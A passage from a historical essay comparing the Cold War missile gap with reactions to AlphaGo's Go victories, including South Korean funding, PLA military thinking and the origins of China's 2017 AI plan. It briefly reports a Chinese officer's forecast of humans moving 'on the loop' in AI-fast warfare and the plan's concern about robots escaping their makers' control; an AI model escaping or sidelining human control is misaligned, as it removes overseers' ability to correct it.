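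The analysts found it hard to give up the forecast because they would have had to prove that the missiles did not exist. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the missiles could have been in the rest of it. Satellites solved this problem. *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (Eisenhower Library, 1958) records a proposal by two scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, for a satellite that would photograph the ground and eject the film in a capsule. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported the following spring that the missile gap was a hoax.

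The *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 1961, most of which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, cut the agencies' figure for Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force still believed there were about 50, a number it inferred partly from the Soviet Union's presumed intentions. According to another version that the office has published, one of the Air Force's reasons was the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy".

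The agencies also estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe. The Soviet missile threat was therefore serious, but mainly to Europe.

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, safety depends on the front runner's lead. The United States misjudged its own lead in missiles. According to Bird and Bird, it was ahead of the Soviet Union in ICBMs by 1961 and probably as early as 1959, when many of its politicians were convinced it was behind.

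### Who gained from the gap

The Air Force was the most obvious beneficiary, because a large Soviet missile force was an argument for a large American one that the Air Force would control. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, estimated far fewer Soviet missiles from the same data. Kaplan also describes how Thomas Lanphier, a Convair executive with contacts in the Air Force, told Senator Stuart Symington in 1958 that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, took the claim to Dulles and then to Eisenhower. A committee investigated the claim and found nothing to support it.

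Another Democratic senator, John F. Kennedy, campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and narrowly won the presidency, though nobody can say how many votes the issue brought him. Within weeks of his inauguration, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that there was no gap. Khrushchev benefited too, gaining some of the influence of a large missile force without building one.

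Most of these people probably believed what they said. Kaplan stresses that even the CIA's sceptics thought the Soviet Union meant to attack if it could. Secrecy also helped the error persist. Eisenhower doubted the gap because he knew how the bomber scare had ended and what the U-2 had photographed, but he would not tell Congress about the spy planes. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

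### What the alarm paid for

The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to take charge of space and missile-defence research. ARPA owed more to the alarm than the other main American responses did, because the armed services had until then guarded their separate rocket programmes. It later paid for the computer network that grew into the internet and for much early research on AI.

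NASA opened in October 1958 and took over the staff and laboratories of an aeronautics agency that dated from 1915. When Eisenhower met Republican leaders on 4 February 1958 (Minnich, 1958, *Legislative Leadership Meeting, Supplementary Notes*), a new space agency was all but certain, but nobody had settled whether it would be civilian or military. Eisenhower chose a civilian one, so the alarm did not put all space research under military control.

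The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 provided student loans, graduate fellowships, and money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957) attributes both this law and the one that created NASA to concern about technological competition with the Soviet Union. But officials and congressmen had been working on student aid before Sputnik, and a House subcommittee held hearings on it in the summer of 1957. Opponents of federal involvement in schools had blocked similar plans for years. The bill seems to have gained the votes to pass, and the word "defense" in its title, because of the alarm over Sputnik.

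The missile programmes were the furthest along. Eisenhower told the council that the all-out American effort began after an earlier report by Killian's committee, which dates from 1955. Kistiakowsky wrote in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian* that the light but powerful nuclear warheads experts had predicted but doubted four years before were now a reality. Engineers could not have done that work in the few months after Sputnik. The scale and speed of the work did change after the launch. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that were first funded, or funded sooner, in response to the Soviet successes.

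### Accidents and a failed summit

On 6 December 1957 a Vanguard rocket rose about a metre from its launch pad and exploded in front of television cameras. By the time the council met in October, engineers had already shipped the rocket to Florida and planned the test for December, so the alarm over Sputnik mainly drew a much larger audience to a risky test rather than causing it to be rushed.

Haste killed people on the Soviet side. In October 1960 a new ICBM exploded on its launch pad, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, and many engineers and soldiers. According to later Russian accounts, Nedelin had wanted a launch before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November, and technicians were repairing the rocket while it was full of fuel. Khrushchev also badly needed a practical missile to replace the one he was bluffing with. The accident is therefore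 reasonable evidence that a race reduces safety, but weaker evidence that talk of a race does.

Belief in the missile gap also seems to have damaged diplomacy. Eisenhower had stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months, partly to help arms control. Bird and Bird report that he allowed them again as political pressure grew to find out how many missiles the Soviets had. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was looking for ICBM sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. The leaders might have failed to agree anyway, especially about Berlin, but this false belief led fairly directly to the flight that gave Khrushchev his reason to walk out.

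### Did American missiles bring Soviet ones?

The American build-up went ahead after the gap had disappeared. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Carl Kaysen, an adviser to Kennedy, asked whether the planned force was too large because it rested on an exaggerated estimate, and whether it might affect a later Soviet build-up. Officials still settled on 1,200 ICBMs, though the United States eventually stopped at 1,054.

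In March 1963 American analysts thought the Soviets would not accept inferiority but were not trying to match American numbers, according to an estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The analysts had earlier overestimated the Soviet missile buildup, and now they underestimated it. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* faults the forecasts of the 1960s for missing how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By October 1972 the Soviets had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a declassified document on The Black Vault.

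The American build-up probably affected the eventual size of the Soviet missile force more than the decision to have one. In September 1961, the American agencies estimated that Soviet work on a better ICBM had begun in about 1958 and that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred launchers all along. Some of the Soviet build-up would therefore have happened without the American one, even though the order of events fits a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which Americans wrongly believed in a huge Soviet force, built their own, and drove the Soviets to build the force Americans had feared.

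### Arms control and the Cuban crisis

Cooperation continued during the alarm. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958, and all three suspended testing until the Soviets resumed in 1961. Sputnik may even have helped, because it led Eisenhower to bring Killian and other scientists into the White House, where several argued for a ban.

The lasting agreements came in 1963, with a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow in June and a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in August. Historians mostly credit the fright of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, public fear of fallout and the years of earlier talks, rather than the race itself. The race may have helped cause the crisis. American officials publicly exposed Khrushchev's bluff in late 1961. He had few missiles that could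 reach the United States from Soviet territory, but many that could reach it from Cuba. Historians generally count this imbalance among his motives for putting missiles in Cuba, along with protecting the island from invasion.

The 1963 treaty did not limit missiles. The two countries first agreed to do that in 1972, and by then each could count the other's launchers by satellite. The alarm had helped the Americans get their satellites sooner.

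### From missiles to private firms

Convair is the part of the story closest to AI today, because it was a private company whose sales benefited from fear of a foreign rival. An AI company that wants government contracts or lighter regulation has a similar reason to describe China as close behind or ahead, whether or not it believes this. Legislators would do well to ask such a company for its evidence and to also consult someone with no contract at stake.

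The comparison is weaker on who sets the pace. Eisenhower's government paid for the rockets and could keep the Army from launching a satellite. AI companies raise most of their own money and choose their own release dates, so they could still hurry even if a president stayed as calm as Eisenhower. They also compete for customers, which neither superpower did with its missiles.

No American analyst had examined a Soviet ICBM, but anybody can test a rival's AI model once it is on sale, so exaggerated claims about it may not last four years, as those about the missile gap did. Unreleased models are harder to check, because satellite photographs can't show what a model can do as they showed how few ICBMs the Soviets had in 1961.

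## The Go matches of 2016 and 2017 and the first reactions

AlphaGo belonged to DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. The program could only play a board game, so its victories lacked the obvious military meaning of Sputnik, and governments, companies and armies drew quite different conclusions from them.

### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and scores the resulting positions, and it can get a rough score by counting the pieces. Neither step works well in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 3.9 billion positions instead of 1.5 million. Positions are also hard to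 score, because the stones are all alike and one that looks useless may decide the game a hundred moves later.

AlphaGo handled both problems with neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, explains in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) that AlphaGo's "policy networks" selected moves and its "value networks" evaluated positions. It could therefore examine only a few promising moves. DeepMind trained it first on games between human experts and then on games it played against itself.

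People took a board game so seriously partly because of the method AlphaGo used. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, compares AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue relied on special hardware and advice from chess champions, and its technology was of little use for anything else. AlphaGo used deep learning, a method based on neural networks with many layers, which engineers were already using to recognise faces and speech.

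### Seoul, March 2016

AlphaGo's opponent in Seoul was Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had dominated professional Go for much of the previous decade. Lynn wrote after the second game that top professionals, including Lee, had been confident of an overwhelming human victory. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the match ran from 9 to 15 March, and every game ended when the loser resigned. DeepMind gave the $1 million prize to charities and Go organisations.

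Kai-Fu Lee writes that the five games drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers. If he means separate people, that is about two in five of China's internet users. But the figure may add up the audiences for the five games, and DeepMind has claimed a smaller audience of over 200 million worldwide. Kai-Fu Lee also had a reason to prefer a large number, since he was arguing that the match had set off an AI boom in which his own fund invested. The audience was huge, but the exact figure is too uncertain to rely on.

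He says most Americans barely noticed the match. If so, it frightened or excited people mainly in countries where Go is popular, although an American company owned the program.

### Wuzhen, May 2017, and the missing broadcast

DeepMind took a stronger version of AlphaGo to Wuzhen, in eastern China, in May 2017. *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (Okun, 2017) reports that this version had learned entirely from games earlier versions played against themselves. AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player then ranked first in the world.

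Quartz reported that Ke lost the first game very narrowly, while Kai-Fu Lee describes AlphaGo as "systematically dismantling him". These accounts can both be right, because DeepMind had trained the program to maximize its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it would give up points to make a small lead safer. DeepMind retired AlphaGo on the last day of the event and, according to the American Go E-Journal (2017), promised to release 50 of the games AlphaGo had played against itself.

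Few people in China could watch the match live. A video editor at a streaming company in Shanghai told Quartz that her employer had already sent staff to Wuzhen when an order banning live broadcasts arrived on 19 May, four days before the first game. A leaked notice also prohibited live text commentary and photographs, and the International Business Times quotes an instruction for websites to withdraw any broadcast they had already announced. Some sites got around the order by copying each move onto their own boards. Google streamed the games on YouTube, which China blocks.

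The government gave no reason for the ban. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* presents it as an attempt to hide a champion's humiliation. The ban came before Ke lost the match, but AlphaGo had already beaten him and dozens of other professionals in fast online games that winter, so officials could have expected him to lose.

The other explanation is Google itself. The company had closed its Chinese search site in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and cyberattacks, and Beijing still blocked most of its services. Reuters (2017) described the match as part of Google's effort to get back into the country. *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017), a report by the news agency AFP, notes that Google's logos were visible in the live video. One Chinese journalist told Quartz that his publication must not name Google at all, and another said he could name the company but not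 write about its products.

Those instructions make Google the likelier reason. A censor who wanted to protect national pride would have suppressed the result, but Chinese newspapers and websites reported it. *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (McDonald, 2017) describes their reports as brief, while Reuters (2017) found that local media covered the match widely. Both motives may have played a part, and McDonald considered the reason unclear.

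The ban weakens the idea that the Wuzhen match shocked the Chinese public as Sputnik had shocked Americans. A government that wanted to use a foreign victory to rally the country is unlikely to have blocked the video. If the public was shocked, it was mostly by the Seoul match a year earlier. Some officials, however, watched the Wuzhen match in person.

### South Korea's trillion won

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game in Seoul, the South Korean government announced that it would spend one trillion won, then about $840 million, on AI research over five years. Part of the money would support a new research centre near the capital. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* quotes the science ministry as saying that companies would set up the centre and the government would then pay for its main projects.

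Samsung, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, the internet company Naver and two telecoms firms, SKT and KT, agreed to take part. According to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*, each planned to invest about 3 billion won. The total of about 18 billion won was less than 2% of what the government had promised, so the companies were risking little.

President Park Geun-hye herself linked the announcement to the match, saying that South Korea was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. But six large companies could hardly have agreed on a joint research centre in two days, so officials had probably been talking to them before the match ended. It was also unclear how much of the trillion won was new money.

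The ministry had clearly planned to make use of the match whatever the result. Tai (2016), in *每个人都希望李世石能赢* ("Everyone hopes Lee Sedol can win"), reported from Seoul after the first game that the ministry had opened a website to teach the public about AI while the match had their attention. The defeat probably explains the fund's timing and fanfare, and possibly its size, but the idea for the fund came before it.

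The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* reported early doubts from analysts, who thought South Korean developers were far behind and would struggle to keep pace with China and the United States. The companies opened their research centre later in 2016, but Park's government did not last long enough to carry out a five-year plan. Parliament impeached her that December over a corruption scandal unrelated to AI.

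Her successors replaced the plan with larger ones. OpenGov Asia (2018) reported a budget of 2.2 trillion won for AI research and infrastructure, intended to help the country catch up with others in the region and depend less on foreign technology. The Government of South Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set aside 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in 2020 alone, 50% more than in 2019. Financial News (2026) reported in September that the government planned to spend 4.7 trillion won on a South Korean model to match the world's best, because foreign companies kept releasing more powerful ones.

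South Korea has therefore kept increasing its spending for ten years, long after the shock of the match wore off. A medium-sized country with large electronics companies would probably have spent heavily on AI anyway. In most of the race models, a competitor as far behind as South Korea was in 2016 also puts no pressure on the leaders to cut safety, so on those models there is little reason to fear this response.

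### Companies that were already competing

Facebook was working on Go before most people had heard of AlphaGo. On 27 January 2016 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a post that his researchers were "getting close" to a program that could win at Go. He wrote that their program could choose a move in a tenth of a second and that the researcher responsible sat about twenty feet from his desk. The same day, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none the previous October.

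Facebook's program, Darkforest, could not have been a response to the Seoul match or even to DeepMind's announcement. The two companies had chosen the same famous problem because recent progress with neural networks had made it look solvable. But the post shows that they were competing for publicity. After AlphaGo's victory, Facebook made Darkforest's code freely available, and in 2018 it did the same with a stronger program that reproduced DeepMind's later methods.

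The Chinese company Tencent is more likely to have reacted to the match. It opened an AI laboratory in Shenzhen in April 2016, a month after the games in Seoul, and its researchers built a Go program called Fine Art, which won an international computer Go tournament in Tokyo in March 2017. AlphaGo's success was very likely one reason they chose to build a Go program. DeepMind had also published its method in the journal *Nature* in January 2016, so other teams knew roughly what to build. But Fine Art was a small part of Tencent's work on AI. As Quartz noted, Tencent's messaging service WeChat had nearly 900 million users, and a company with that much data had good commercial reasons to invest in AI whoever won at Go.

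Some Chinese scientists wanted to challenge AlphaGo with a program of their own, plainly in reaction to the match in Seoul. Reuters' *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google’s AlphaGo* (2016) appeared sixteen days after the last game. Kania wrote in 2017 that the scientists had apparently not managed to mount the challenge.

This rivalry put no one in danger. A company that rushes out a weak Go program loses some games and may be embarrassed. The contest over Go can show whether a public success made rivals work faster, but not whether they cut corners on safety, because Go programs needed few safety precautions.

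### A teacher and a partner

Many Go experts did not see the matches as a race. South Korea's Go association gave AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, the highest professional rank, soon after it beat the country's most famous player. Ke Jie called his match the greatest honour of his life, according to Sixth Tone (2017), and said AlphaGo now played like "a god of Go".

Jianlun Qian taught Go to about fifty preschool children in Wuzhen. He told MIT Technology Review (*China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*) that AlphaGo's victory in 2016 had made him fear for the game. A year later he did not care about the results and was thinking about how AI could help his pupils. The organisers at Wuzhen encouraged this view by arranging games in which professional players teamed up with AlphaGo.

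Researchers also treated the program as something to learn from. *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) brought together Taiwanese computer scientists and Go professionals, and proposed combining human and machine intelligence to teach the game. *从AlphaGo到平行智能* ("From AlphaGo to parallel intelligence", 2016), published in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*, placed the victory in a line of research on game-playing computers going back to the 1950s. On that view, the match was the latest result in an international science, and it was incidental that an American company had obtained it.

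Minlie Huang of Tsinghua University in Beijing told MIT Technology Review that China should concentrate on basic research, which needs long-term planning, and not rush into whatever use of AI was popular at the time. This is almost the opposite of the lesson that talk of a race encourages. His colleague Jie Tang said that as many as 120 students were turning up for a machine-learning course with 60 places. The matches may have attracted some of them, though the salaries at AI companies would have done so too.

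These reactions come from people with a professional interest in Go or AI, so they don't represent China as a whole. But they show that even in China, whose champion lost, some people saw the demonstration without concluding that the country must hurry.

### What Chinese officers took from the match

The Chinese armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), reacted quickly. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, draws on Chinese military journals, newspapers, patents and official plans. Kania writes that the PLA has traditionally learned from other countries' wars, but that in this case a game had deeply influenced its thinking about AI.

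Soon after the Seoul match, researchers from the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology held a workshop on it. The journal *China Military Science* published a summary, which Kania dates to 2 April 2016, eighteen days after the last game. The summary's title mentions both the match and the "intelligentization" of military command, the PLA's term for building AI into the way it fights.

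Kania says that the match captured the PLA's imagination "at the highest levels". That August, the Joint Staff Department, which helps China's top military body command its forces, published an article in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. The department cited AlphaGo's victory as a demonstration of AI's "tremendous potential" in commanding and planning operations and in supporting decisions. The article is better evidence for Kania's claim than the workshop, which would be weak evidence alone because academics hold workshops about many things.

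The military writers were mainly interested in using AI to help commanders make decisions. A commander has to work out what is happening from incomplete reports, compare possible plans and choose one before the enemy acts. The writers expected AI to process the reports faster, suggest plans and estimate how each would turn out. They also hoped it would make up for human weaknesses such as tiredness. An article in the *PLA Daily* in June 2017, shortly after the Wuzhen match, compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy.

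Three days after the match in Seoul, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College went further in an article predicting a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which fighting becomes too fast for human minds to follow. People would then be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", supervising the machines and keeping the final authority but no longer taking part in every decision. This conclusion is the most relevant to safety because it implies that waiting for human approval could lose a battle.

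Other Chinese officers and experts disagreed. Two of them warned in September 2017 that AI was not "all powerful" and that the PLA should choose carefully where to use it. Others doubted that a machine could master the creative side of command. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to move early to full autonomy, partly because its commanders dislike giving up control even to their subordinates. Zhu (2017), in *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, began with the Wuzhen match and asked how AI might matter to defence and how to deal with the dangers of its misuse. Zhu was a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, so people inside the military were raising these dangers too.

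The comparison between Go and war has an obvious weakness. Both Go players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can easily play millions of practice games. A commander has none of these advantages. PLA researchers recognised part of the problem, noting that data about real operations was scarce and data about an enemy scarcer still.

This helps to explain why they turned to war games, where a program can practise. The PLA had little recent combat experience and already relied heavily on computer simulations to train its officers. AlphaGo had surprised professionals with moves no person would have played, and military commentators thought a similar program could give trainees an opponent with unexpected tactics. In September 2017 a program called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat human teams seven to one in a war-gaming contest at the National Defense University. Kania (2019)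 described the growing use of AI in Chinese war games as "inspired in part by AlphaGo".

Work on computerised command began long before the match. Liu Zhong's team at the National University of Defense Technology started in 2006, and by December 2015 some units had the team's new system, at least for trials. A professor at the National Defense University published a book about AI-driven warfare in the early 2000s. Chinese researchers had studied Deep Green, an American military project of the 2000s that aimed to predict how a commander's plans would turn out. They had also studied the Pentagon's more recent strategy of using AI and robotics to stay ahead of its rivals.

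The match therefore prompted the seminars and probably encouraged the war games, but it did not start the PLA's interest in AI. American military programmes seem to have mattered at least as much. Kania reports that the PLA feared another "generational gap" between its forces and those of the United States, like the one in information technology. That fear fits the security dilemma better than it fits an explanation based on the Go match, since it came from watching what a powerful possible enemy was doing with its weapons.

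Twenty months after a program owned by an American company won a match in Seoul, Chinese officers' articles about that match had become part of an argument in Washington for competing harder with China. Kania used the seminars as part of her evidence that the PLA was pursuing military AI, and she urged the American military to recognise it as a "true peer competitor". She also warned of an arms race and recommended looking for ways to reduce the danger. Yet she acknowledged that the PLA was still at an early stage of speculation and experiment, that its officers probably disagreed among themselves, and that it did not appear to have a formal strategy for AI.

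## Whether the Go matches caused China's 2017 AI plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, about eight weeks after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in Wuzhen. Its best-known goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to a popular account, AlphaGo's victories shocked China's leaders into adopting the plan, as Sputnik had shocked the United States.

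If the account is right, the Go matches are a clear case of a milestone demonstration pushing a government into a race. Americans also used the account, whether or not it is right, to argue that their country must hurry.

### Where the story comes from

The New York Times linked the Go matches to the plan on the day the plan came out, in an article that AI Business reprinted as *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017). Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the newspaper that Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016 had profoundly affected the country's politicians. They called it a sort of Sputnik moment that had opened the way for new funding. The article went slightly further and described AlphaGo's success as one of the strongest motivations for the plan. As Quartz noted, the Times did not name the professors, so other people cannot ask them which politicians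 they meant.

Two weeks later, The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world’s first AI* (2017), an article about a possible second Sputnik, repeated the professors' remark and quoted an industry analyst who called AI a two-horse race. Later that year, Gregory Allen wrote in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* that China had learned from the Seoul match that AI would decide economic and military superiority, and that it was behind.

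Kai-Fu Lee made the story famous in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). In an extract that the Asia Society published, he describes looking out of his office window at Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, during the Wuzhen match. He says people there took AlphaGo's victories as both a challenge and an inspiration. Lee is a good witness to the mood among investors and engineers, but he was not in the State Council. A Belfer Center paper from Harvard that summarises his book nevertheless starts the story with President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat and says Xi set the plan's targets himself.

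Newsweek (2019) also followed Lee in dating the start of the AI race to Ke Jie's loss. It cited $4.5 billion from private investors as evidence of the money that followed, but that figure covers the five years to the end of 2017, more than four of which had passed when Ke lost.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a more careful version in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He writes that China had already committed to investing heavily in science and technology, and that AlphaGo made the government focus more on AI.

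Many of these accounts depend on each other. The Verge took the professors' remark from the Times, while Newsweek and the Belfer Center relied on Lee. The only direct testimony comes from two unnamed advisers, who spoke about politicians, and one investor, who spoke about his neighbours.

### What the government had already begun

The dates are better evidence than the testimony.

| Date | Event |
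|---|---|
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that gives priority to smart manufacturing |
| July 2015 | Internet Plus guidelines, which include AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in Seoul |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies issue a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | Senior engineers propose a major national AI programme |
| September 2016 | An expert committee meets to plan a strategy up to 2030 |
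| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI |
| February 2017 | AI becomes one of China's science "megaprojects" |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie in Wuzhen |
| 8 July 2017 | The State Council completes the 2017 plan |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council publishes it |

The Chinese government had written AI into its industrial policy before the Go match in Seoul. Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, pointed this out in a Chinese journal soon after the match. Smart manufacturing, the main direction of Made in China 2025, depended partly on AI, and the Internet Plus guidelines called for faster breakthroughs in core AI technologies. Deng also mentioned that the heads of the search company Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek had called for a national AI strategy at the annual meetings of China's legislature and its advisory body. Those meetings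 ran from 3 to 16 March 2016 and overlapped with the match, but Baidu's head, Robin Li, had already asked for a state-backed AI project at the 2015 meetings.

Triolo and Goodrich (2018) observe in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

The May 2016 plan was probably not a reaction to the Seoul match, which had taken place only two months earlier. Its text presents it as a way of carrying out the 2015 Internet Plus guidelines, and four agencies would have struggled to agree on a new policy in two months.

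Comparing the 2016 and 2017 plans also counts against the idea of a panic. In 2016 the agencies wanted China's overall AI technology and industry to keep pace with the rest of the world by 2018, and several of its AI companies to lead globally. In 2017 the State Council set much the same goals for 2020, though its wording, "globally advanced levels", was slightly more demanding. Still, a government frightened by a rival's success would not normally give itself two more years to catch up.

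### How the plan came to be written

Li Meng, a deputy science minister, explained the plan's origin to reporters the day after its release. According to a transcript from China's State Council Information Office (2017), he said that Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's academies had proposed a major national AI programme in July 2016. The leadership quickly accepted the idea and ordered a plan. The science ministry, the main economic planning agency and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted it, with help from several hundred experts.

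Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a notice from one of the universities involved, supports part of this account. It reports that the Academy of Engineering met on 1 September 2016 to found an expert committee for "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", its name for a new generation of AI. The science ministry had asked the Academy for a medium- and long-term strategy to lead in AI by 2030. The experts' instructions therefore included the 2030 target, which later alarmed many Americans, almost nine months before Ke Jie lost.

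The Wuzhen match cannot have caused the plan. By the time the match began, the committee had existed for months, the government had made AI a megaproject, and Premier Li Keqiang had mentioned AI in his annual report for the first time. The State Council completed the plan six weeks after the last game. Six weeks was enough time to change a few paragraphs or the publicity, but not to consult hundreds of experts and get the ministries to agree.

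The Seoul match is harder to rule out as a cause. Xu and his colleagues made their proposal four months after it, so they could plausibly have been reacting to the match, but it is unclear whether they had begun work before March.

*Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) gives an idea of how members of the Academy argued for a programme. Pan Yunhe mentions that AlphaGo's victory shocked the media, and later uses AlphaGo as an example of turning large amounts of data into knowledge. But he gives more space to China's practical needs. More than 330 Chinese cities were trying to build "intelligent city" systems, and sales of industrial robots had grown by 54% in 2014, to 56,000. China's data centres used as much electricity as the Three Gorges power station generated, and DeepMind had shown that software could make a data centre more efficient.

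Pan also thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within the next 60 years. He wanted China to invest in AI quickly, but he did not expect a race to build AGI and had no reason to think a small lead would be decisive.

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that in July 2016 the government announced 15 science megaprojects for 2030, on subjects such as quantum communication and neuroscience, but did not add AI until seven months later. Officials may have settled most of the list before the Seoul match, but they could have added a sixteenth project sooner if the match had alarmed them as much as the popular account suggests.

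### What China learned from American plans

American policy may have influenced the plan as much as AlphaGo did. The White House published two reports on AI in October 2016 and another that December. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote his study at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Chinese internet searches for AI rose sharply when the first of them appeared, though the year's biggest rise followed AlphaGo's victory. Other analysts had seen similarities between the reports and the 2017 plan, and Ding thinks the American government may have unintentionally provided a template. He warns that this interpretation could be "mirror-imaging", the mistake of assuming that other people interpret events as you do.

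The American reports cannot have started the Chinese project, because the Academy's committee met a month before the first of them. They could still have affected what went into the plan and how urgent it seemed. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the State Council's passage on foreign competition refers to developed countries that were issuing AI strategies and trying to attract talent. The opening section on why China needed a plan does not mention Go.

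In a lecture to China's legislature, the computer scientist Tieniu Tan also compared the plan with other countries' national AI strategies (*Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, 2018). Canada announced its strategy in March 2017, four months before China did, although no Canadian champion had lost to AlphaGo. Governments in several countries could see that neural networks had begun to work, that companies were paying large sums for researchers, and that other governments were making plans.

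The plan also had domestic causes. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes the science ministry as the driving force behind it. The ministry was losing influence, and AI offered a way to stay relevant because officials could link it to almost every other science programme. The 2017 plan put a new AI office inside the ministry. Ding also saw signs of a struggle over AI policy in the May 2016 plan, which had divided responsibility among four agencies.

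### Competition, targets and safety in the plan

The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to gain a "first-mover advantage". It linked AI to national security and wanted the armed forces to use AI in command, war games and equipment. It also admitted that China was behind, with few original results in basic theory or algorithms, and weaknesses in advanced chips.

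But a country can compete without believing that somebody must lose. The State Council also wanted AI to help with an ageing population, health care, pollution and city services, and with surveillance, which it described as maintaining social stability. It encouraged foreign companies to open research centres in China and Chinese companies to work with leading foreign universities. It described AI as an opportunity China must not miss, but did not predict disaster if another country succeeded first.

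The targets grow more ambitious over three stages:

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels abroad | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
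| 2030 | World-leading levels, and the main centre of innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and norms |

Ding cites a market estimate of about 15 billion yuan for the core industry in 2017, so the first target meant tenfold growth in three years. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as AI, and the line between core and related industries is vague. The targets concern sales and broad standing in technology, and none required China to build a particular system before the United States did.

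The plan also covers safety in more detail than the popular account suggests. The State Council promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI and wanted rules for tracing who was responsible when something went wrong. It proposed tests for AI products, early warnings of risks, and supervision of how algorithms are designed and used. It also offered to work with other countries on shared problems, including what the translators call "robot alienation", which seems to mean robots escaping their makers' control.

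These were promises, and the plan gives few details of who would run the tests or what would happen to a system that failed. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and part of the section concerns state secrets and cybersecurity. So the plan does not prove that China was careful. But we would expect a frightened government trying to win a race to treat safety work as a delay. The State Council instead gave its goals for rules the same deadlines as its goals for technology. Creemers and colleagues described the plan's attention to law and ethics as "uncommonly foresighted".

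### Cause, accelerant or afterthought

Ding's main finding is that the plan formalised programmes that already existed. He calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan, since local governments and companies were already making their own plans. The city of Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund the month before. He also traces the plan's methods to a 2006 science programme that launched 16 megaprojects.

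This makes it hard to argue that China would have had no AI plan without the Go matches. Ding counts the Seoul match as "one turning point" in China's view of AI, though he relies on the same two professors for its effect on officials. Synced (2020), describing a survey by AI experts from 12 Chinese institutions, labels the plan "2015–2030". If Synced took those dates from the experts, they may have seen the plan as part of work that began before the Seoul match, but a date in a label is weak evidence.

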